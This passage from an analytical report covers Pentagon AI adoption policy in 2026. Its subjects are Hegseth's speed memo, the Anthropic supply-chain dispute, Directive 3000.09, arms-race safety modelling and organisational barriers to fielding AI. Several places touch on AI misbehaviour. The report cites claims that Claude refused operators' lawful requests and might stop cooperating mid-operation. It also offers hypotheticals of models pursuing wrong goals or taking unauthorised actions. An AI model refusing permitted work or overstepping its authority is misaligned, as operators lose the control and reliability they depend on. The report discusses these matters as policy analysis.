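The memo turns this judgement into orders. Hegseth makes the 30-day target for adopting new models a "primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wants removed include delays in testing, certification and authorisations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network.

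The board can't waive the laws that require operational testing, but much of what governs military AI is only policy. According to KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of responsible AI, pointed out that the Pentagon's six tenets on the subject come from a memo, not an instruction. Directive 3000.09 is also departmental policy.

Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI, and told the CDAO to rank other projects by speed and impact. None of the performance measures in the memo is an error rate, although "mission impact" could include errors if the CDAO chose to count them. A programme manager whose project is ranked partly on speed has a reason to see a long test as a delay.

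### When waiting costs more than failing

According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees this work, believes the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. That view has some merit, because the harm caused by delay is easy to miss. For example, test reports don't include the death of a soldier killed by a drone that better software would have stopped.

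Suppose a new system for shooting down drones would save four soldiers a month, so 12 would die during a three-month delay for testing. If there is a 20% chance that the tests find a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, testing saves six lives on average, and the force should deploy the system at once. If the fault could kill 300 people, testing saves 60 lives on average, and the force should wait. Officials have to guess the 20% before anyone has run the tests, so they could easily disagree about it. Still, the right answer clearly depends on the system's role, and Hegseth did not distinguish between roles in his sentence about alignment.

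Hegseth's later memo of September 28 tells approvers to treat delay as a risk when they consider counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They should give interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk, and they may not repeat a safety review unless something material has changed. This order suits its subject better than the earlier one, because speed is reasonable when the targets are mostly machines and drones keep coming during the review. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty for someone who approves a system that then fails, so officials have more to answer for when they are cautious than when they are hasty.

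Critics of the general policy make two different arguments. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting decisions makes killing easier, and therefore makes war easier to start (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Better software would not remove that objection and might strengthen it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disputes that safety and speed conflict. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," he told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). In his view, testing lets operators learn where a system is weak before an enemy exposes the weakness.

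Daniels is probably right about common failures, which make a force lose battles as well as lives. His argument is weaker for rare ones. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses hardly affects a unit's performance in a short war, so a commander who cares only about winning has little reason to spend a month looking for it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In the memo, Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and said the Pentagon must use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Anthropic had such a policy, and its model Claude was already in wide use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

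Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which the company's contracts had never included. He called frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making them more reliable.

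According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. They are less contradictory than he suggests, because a military that depends on an essential product has a supply problem if the supplier may refuse to provide it.

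Hegseth made the designation on March 3 under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The designation allows the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. The war with Iran, in which US forces were using Claude, had begun three days earlier.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different answers:

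| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two judges to one |
| Status in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, under challenge |

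The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority of the Washington judges concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon had given itself until September 30 to end all activities involving Anthropic. By November 13, Anthropic had challenged the appeal ruling, but the second designation still stood, and it alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

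The appeal ruling brings the dispute closer to CNAS's argument than its origins suggest. Steptoe reports that the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and warned that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. A model that refuses its operators' lawful instructions is misaligned in CNAS's narrow sense, whether or not the refusal is justified. But Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the dispute began with the contract. The government was mainly worried about what Anthropic wanted, and treated the model's behaviour as evidence of that.

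The government also told the court that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Amodei had written in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Both statements could be true if the exchange came after February or was a general discussion of the terms, but the summaries of the ruling don't settle the point.

For intelligence analysis and planning, the binding constraint was permission. Claude was capable enough for US forces to use it in a war, and lifting the designation would by itself allow them to use it again. For fully autonomous weapons, permission was not strictly the binding constraint if Amodei was right about reliability, because the weapons would have been unreliable even with Anthropic's consent. The Pentagon gave up a model it was using every day over two exceptions that, Amodei said, had not to his knowledge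 slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude at all.

If one company refuses a use, an armed force may also be able to turn to another company's model. The Pentagon has agreements with seven or eight other companies, which accepted "lawful operational use". If each of eight suppliers had a 70% chance of refusing some use, independently of the others, all eight would refuse only about 6% of the time. When Claude is unavailable but other models are not, the Pentagon loses only the difference in capability between Claude and the best model it can still buy. That difference could be large in some months and negligible in others, because the leading developers keep overtaking each other.

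### Which objections better models could answer

Amodei objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, but he limits this claim to frontier models "today" and allows that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. In principle, this objection would no longer apply if a later model met an agreed failure rate under realistic conditions. The disagreement would then be about which failure rate is low enough and who gets to measure it.

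He argues separately that without oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops do, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. Some of those guardrails might be technical, such as a dependable way to call off an attack. Others would be rules about who is accountable for a strike, and making a model more accurate doesn't create those rules.

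Amodei's objection to surveillance grows stronger as models improve. US agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. These records were less threatening when somebody had to read them, but a capable model could combine them into a profile of each person in the country. If an agency had a million profiles to compile and each took an analyst a day, it would need about 4,000 analysts for a year. A model that compiled each profile in a minute for a few cents would remove the need for those analysts, and making it more accurate would make the surveillance more effective. Amodei says the law has not caught up, so a new law could meet his objection.

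Perfect evidence that Claude would do exactly what the Pentagon wanted would not have reassured someone who objected to what the Pentagon might want.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is less restrictive than officials sometimes suggest. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original 2012 version as aiming to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures", which are p and L in the break-even formula. The directive requires realistic testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, Army Recognition reports. The exemptions include crew-supervised defences that must react in seconds,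 such as the Navy's guns against incoming missiles.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An officer who activates a weapon for a certain area and hour might satisfy the directive without ever seeing the target.

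Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is in practice, or whether it has ever stopped a bad design. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on how the process applied to any particular weapon.

The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by early September. CSIS notes that Trump also ordered annual reviews, which puts the policy on a fixed cycle for the first time. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to use the last week of the 90 days to build in human control. No updated version appears to have become public by late November, so officials may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes don't worry him much because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though this reasoning applies better to failures that lose battles than to rare ones.

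Congress could write some of these limits into statute, which the Barrier Removal Board can't waive. The Senate's version of this year's defence authorisation bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS reported that the bill had yet to reach the Senate floor. It also points out that the bill bars planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define those levels, so the bill would write a vague phrase from the directive into law without clarifying it.

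### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Campaigners wanted the conference to use this text as the basis for one year of treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

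*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the conference ended early on November 21 with an agreement to keep working for another two years, but no mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow almost fiftyfold over those two years.

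In the meantime, the laws of war still require forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whether or not a machine picks the target. But those laws set no maximum failure rate or testing standard for software. Even a new protocol might largely exclude frontier models, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, not models that draft a list of 500 targets for officers to approve.

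### Why rivals may both accept too much risk

Even if every government preferred careful testing, each might skip it for fear that the others would. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a simple version of this problem. It concerns teams competing to build the first transformative AI, but the logic applies in part to armed forces.

Their model has n teams. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability s. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's victory. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

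Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x makes disaster more likely by x in the cases where it wins, which are 1/n of the total. That costs it x/n. It also raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. Cutting safety stops paying when the cost and the gain are equal, which gives

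s = μ / (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and total enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Full safety wouldn't last without an agreement, because a team facing a fully safe rival does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82. It would then win two races in three, for an expected payoff of 0.54.

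If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety. With four teams instead of two, safety falls back to 0.5 even at that lower enmity. Doubling μ also restores full safety in the two-team race with total enmity, because skill then matters more than haste. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

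Hegseth's memo refers to an "AI arms race" and concludes that speed wins, so it reads like a move in this game. But several of the model's assumptions fit military AI poorly.

Adopting a better logistics planner isn't a race for a single prize, though building a superintelligent system might be. An army that adopts the planner three months after its rival loses three months of better logistics, but it can study the rival's mistakes in the meantime.

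The model also assumes that a disaster leaves both sides with nothing. Most military failures are smaller and hurt some parties more than others. When a failure mainly hurts the force that deployed the system, that force has more reason to be careful than the model suggests. When it mainly hurts civilians in a third country, both rivals may neglect the risk even if neither is in a hurry. The assumption fits best where an error could start a nuclear war.

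In the model, safety is also purely a competitive disadvantage. If Daniels is right that testing makes systems more effective, competition will encourage some kinds of testing. Competitors will then be under pressure to skimp mainly on precautions with little immediate military benefit, such as searching for rare misalignment or checking for civilians a second time.

Finally, the teams can't make an agreement and check that the others keep it. States are in roughly the same position after the Geneva conference. Verification would be hard because a state can inspect a missile silo from space but can't see how many trials another state ran before installing a software update.

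### Chinese writing on control

The pressure depends partly on how fast China is willing to go. In public, China emphasizes control. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations.

The last of these is close to a worry about alignment, and it appeared in a diplomatic paper years before frontier models made it pressing. The definition is very permissive, though, because a weapon had to have all five features to count. A drone that hunted people with no supervision would fall outside it if it had a working off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't turn off, so China would have given up almost nothing by banning one.

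Chinese military writers have taken both sides of the argument about speed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reported that some strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected combat to become too fast for human thought, pushing people out of many decisions. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of later Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for war, about poor data and about vulnerability to cyberattack. American weapons testers have similar concerns, and the Pentagon has cut their office.

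The PLA also has a political reason to care about control. It answers to the Communist Party rather than the state, and Party leaders have always insisted on its absolute loyalty. A system that acted on its own goals would be a problem for them even if it fought well. This concern might make the PLA slower to hand authority to AI, but it might equally lead Chinese leaders to prefer obedient machines to officers whose loyalty they doubt.

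None of this writing is an order, and most of it predates AI agents that can work for hours. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments have no comparable agreement on conventional targeting or cyber operations. If PLA commanders distrust their AI systems as much as the writers Bresnick cites do, the United States would lose less by testing its own systems for another month than Hegseth's memo implies. American officials could rely on that only if they had good intelligence about what the PLA has deployed, and the memo gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to speed up their own deployments.

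## The case that organisations, not models, set the limit

A defence secretary can order the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but the forces may not be able to do so. On one influential view, they take years to absorb a new technology, however good it is, because they first have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and move money. If that is right, more capable models and better-aligned models would both make less difference than their developers expect.

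### Adoption capacity and diffusion

Michael Horowitz, who later led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. In his account, change is hardest for old organisations with a fixed idea of their main task and easier for those that experiment. Frontier models are cheap by military standards, so on this theory the need for organisational change should limit their adoption more than money does.

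The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries. He calls it the "innovation fallacy" to assume that whoever invents a technology gains the most from it. As Steckler summarises his work, military advantage depends on the capacity to spread a technology through the force. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and says armed forces take years to absorb AI. Suppose the lead is six months, the US military needs three years to put a model into service, and the Chinese military needs two. China would then have an equivalent model in service six months before the United States. (Nobody has published a reliable figure for how long either military actually takes.)

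Both theories mainly explain delays in adoption, whereas CNAS is concerned with whether anyone would permit a use at all. A capable, trusted system might take five years to reach most units even if nobody refused it.

### Eight barriers

Steckler builds on Horowitz and Ding to explain why the US military will struggle to adopt AI. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. His case study is autonomous drones, and he sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups.

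| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best models need |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the general running the Army's aviation centre warned that too many drones would take away from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone's airframe and another its munition |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
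| Industrial challenges | A Ukrainian drone maker pays its average worker about $500 a month, a tenth of comparable US wages |
| Testing and evaluation | The THAAD missile defence system began testing in 1995 and entered service in 2008 |
| Integration complexities | Units have to keep drones, helicopters and artillery fire out of each other's way |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

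None of Steckler's eight barriers is about an AI system's aims, although alignment could come up under testing or oversight. Steckler does not estimate how much delay each barrier causes. The benefit of removing one also depends on whether the delays happen one after another or at the same time. Suppose a system needs 15 months for security approval, 24 for training and 36 for production. If these happen one after another, they take 75 months, and saving a year on any of them saves a year overall. If they all start together, they take 36 months, and only faster production shortens the total.

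Most of Steckler's cases are failures, so they can't show how often the military adopts something quickly. He reports one success. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. By contrast, the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

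### Replicator

In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative and promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025, the initiative had delivered only hundreds of drones, mostly Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so even 900 would last less than two and a half hours.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, had chosen to use the services' existing money, presenting this as a way to move faster without "new bureaucracy". But this left her team dependent on existing bureaucracies. The services required the team to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and some of the officers making those decisions may have lacked the technical expertise. Responsibility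 for the Switchblade was split between two offices.

A separate budget would not have been enough. American factories had little capacity to make drones in bulk, and the country restricts Chinese components in its weapons. One manufacturer says that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. Replicator also gave units drones without new doctrine on how to use them, and the Switchblade performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine. No single barrier was therefore binding under the strict definition.

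Production limits affect more than drones. The chief strategy officer of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete for engines with data centre developers, who buy the same ones in bulk for their generators. So the growth of civilian AI may be slowing production of some military machines that would use AI.

### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

The Army had early evidence that drones and helicopters could work well together. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones from a unit called Task Force ODIN. The brigade's commander said missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft operated alone and up to 95% when paired. That would cut failures by as much as three-quarters. However, these are his own figures, and the paired aircraft may have flown easier missions.

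From 2014 the Army tried putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command, mainly to fill the gap left by retiring its scout helicopters. It chose the Shadow because soldiers knew it and its manufacturer had designed it to work with the Apache. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were already busy, and the drone's controls were badly integrated into the cockpit. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat.

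The Army persisted with the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler blames a culture that rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to report problems. In 2021 the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024 the Army still published papers praising the idea, months after announcing the end of the programme.

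A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone for reconnaissance, while aviation units considered it "just a liability". Both used the same drone, so this is good evidence that a system's usefulness depends on the organisation around it. But a drone that launched quickly and flew in bad weather would have helped too, so the drone's limited capabilities were also part of the problem.

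The Army in this case adopted a system that did not suit its role and kept it for a decade, which also suggests that slowness to adopt technology is not the only problem in armed forces. If officers' careers depended on reporting success with an AI planner, they might be equally slow to report that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

### The captain who waited

The warship captain who delayed an AI update while fighting the Houthis in 2024 could support either account. He may have distrusted the software, in which case more evidence about its performance should have persuaded him. Steckler thinks it more likely that nobody had taught his crew how to use it or what to do when it failed. In that case, even excellent test results might not have been enough.

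The captain may also have had a simpler reason. He only delayed the update, so he may have wanted to install it somewhere safer. Changing a warship's software in the middle of a fight is risky whether or not the software uses AI, and THAAD failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. Waiting can be dangerous too, as the Patriot crew at Dhahran found when their corrected software arrived a day late.

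We don't know what would have changed the captain's mind, but nothing suggests he worried that the software had aims of its own. The story is therefore better evidence that commanders need assurance and training than that worries about alignment are keeping them from using AI.

### Whether software spreads faster

One reply to Steckler is that software doesn't need a factory, and access to it has spread quickly. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 and passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that it had 1.2 million users by late April, and Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that it passed two million weekly users in September.

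It is less clear how heavily people use GenAI.mil. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June that 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). But the Department of War said that 1.6 million had used the platform at all in its first six months. If both figures describe GenAI.mil, about 94% of the people who had tried it used it daily, which seems implausible. The department also counted "tens of millions" of prompts over those months, or fewer than 63 per user. Many users joined late, but that still looks more like occasional use than daily use.

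Most of the known tasks are clerical. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked the platform for memos, slides and award packages, though some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Michael said in June that he was talking about "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command".

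One well-known example of AI saving the Pentagon time is a report to Congress that takes five hours to draft instead of 200. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on every one, it would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 137 full-time staff. That would be useful, but it would hardly change an organisation of 3.5 million people. Rogelberg also finds the quality of the work unproven. One official said his team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years, but did not say which report it was.

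Civilian agencies have published better data. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, reported from usage logs that about 65% of its staff never used its chat tool during an evaluation. In a survey, only 26% of respondents said they had not used it, so surveys can greatly overstate adoption if users are more likely to answer. Of the 72 respondents who had avoided the tool, 39 used other AI tools, which means they were not resisting AI in general.

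Getting beyond clerical work seems to take people as well as software. In May the Pentagon began a 180-day pilot that places technical experts in operational units (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Members of the pilot's task force built the 101st Airborne's cyber agent in a tent at Fort Campbell. MeriTalk reports that another of the task force's agents cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the task force leader's own figures, but the units' experience fits Horowitz's theory, since they already had access to the models and needed help changing how they worked.

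Software faces barriers similar to those Steckler describes. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon is short of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluation capacity. A security clearance takes most of a year, and vendors' contracts often stop the Pentagon from training AI on data from its own operations. Permission to run a system on a military network can take 12 to 18 months. If a developer releases a new model every four months, the approved version will be at least three releases old by then. A delay that long is almost a permanent limit, because the military never has the current model.

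GenAI.mil has done only slightly better than that. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for the platform in February and made it available on August 31. At METR's estimated rate of progress, AI time horizons nearly triple in that time.

The clearest sign of rapid spread in more consequential work is Maven, whose number of users grew about fivefold in roughly a year. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. But having an account doesn't show how someone uses it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, and Kane and Chaudhry found no official statement on the projects' status. The reply to Steckler is therefore right about access, but it is much less certain to be right about changes in how the military fights.

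### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September, is the Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to remove these barriers. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to build it, and a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the target for initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

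The early milestones are mostly organisational. The team was due to direct the services on robotics careers by December 4, consult Congress about new powers by December 31, and nominate a commander by January 7. Setting up a new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

A command with its own acquisition powers could fix some of what went wrong with Replicator. It would depend less on the services' contracts, and one headquarters could manage both a drone and its munition. Career paths in robotics would give soldiers a reason to become experts. But central control doesn't guarantee speed. Steckler notes that a single office has run the F-35 fighter programme across three services since 2001, yet the programme has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. A new headquarters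 also can't supply batteries that American factories don't make. And it could repeat the Army's mistake with the Shadow on a much larger scale, unless units have a safe way to report that a system is failing.

### What a major war would change

Steckler expects a war with an equal opponent to remove political obstacles first and bureaucratic ones soon after. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Culture would change more slowly because leaders would cling to familiar weapons until the harm of doing so became obvious. Ukraine's leaders also resisted small attack drones at first. Testing would speed up, though commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk.

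The barriers that would remain are mostly shortages of components, factories and trained people, all of which take time to build up. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. It took this long even though the F-16 was a proven aircraft and Ukraine was fighting for its survival.

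Most military AI works only with a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut in a war, The Cipher Brief points out. It adds that OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud. The Army is in the early stages of developing AI that can work without reliable communications.

War could also remove the alignment constraint without making any model better aligned. Suppose that in peacetime commanders can tolerate at most one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks in a given role. If war makes each task 20 times as valuable and the loss from a failure stays the same, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 500. Commanders could then accept a model that oversteps once in 1,000 tasks. But where a failure could widen the war, the loss would grow too, and the requirement might become stricter. A shortage of drone batteries, by contrast, would not ease if commanders accepted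 more risk.

### Where the two accounts compete

The organisational account is much stronger for cheap attack drones. A narrow target recogniser has no hidden aims, so evidence about alignment would do little to get more drones into the field. Militaries would still lack the necessary production, training and doctrine.

The accounts disagree most directly about intelligence analysis and planning on classified networks. From outside, a headquarters that has not connected its databases looks much like one that is withholding data because it distrusts the model. One way to distinguish them is to finish the engineering work and see what the commander does. If the commander gives the model access immediately, the organisation was the limit. If the commander still waits for evidence about the model's conduct, CNAS is right that distrust of the model was the limit. So far the Pentagon has widened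 access without such evidence, which favours the organisational account.

Like CNAS, Steckler concludes that trust will determine how widely the military uses AI. But he is mostly talking about whether a system works and whether soldiers know how to use it. A model could satisfy him on both points and still have aims that worry CNAS.

For agents that conduct cyber operations or issue orders themselves, the two accounts more plausibly describe successive limits. An agent can't misuse a command system it isn't connected to, so alignment becomes pressing only after the organisational work is done. That could happen soonest in cyber operations, which need no drone factories and relatively few people. Large fleets of machines directed by a frontier model would take much longer, because production and doctrine have to come first. If the Barrier Removal Board and Autonomous Warfare Command succeed,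 alignment will be more likely to become the binding constraint in these roles, because fewer other requirements will be unmet.
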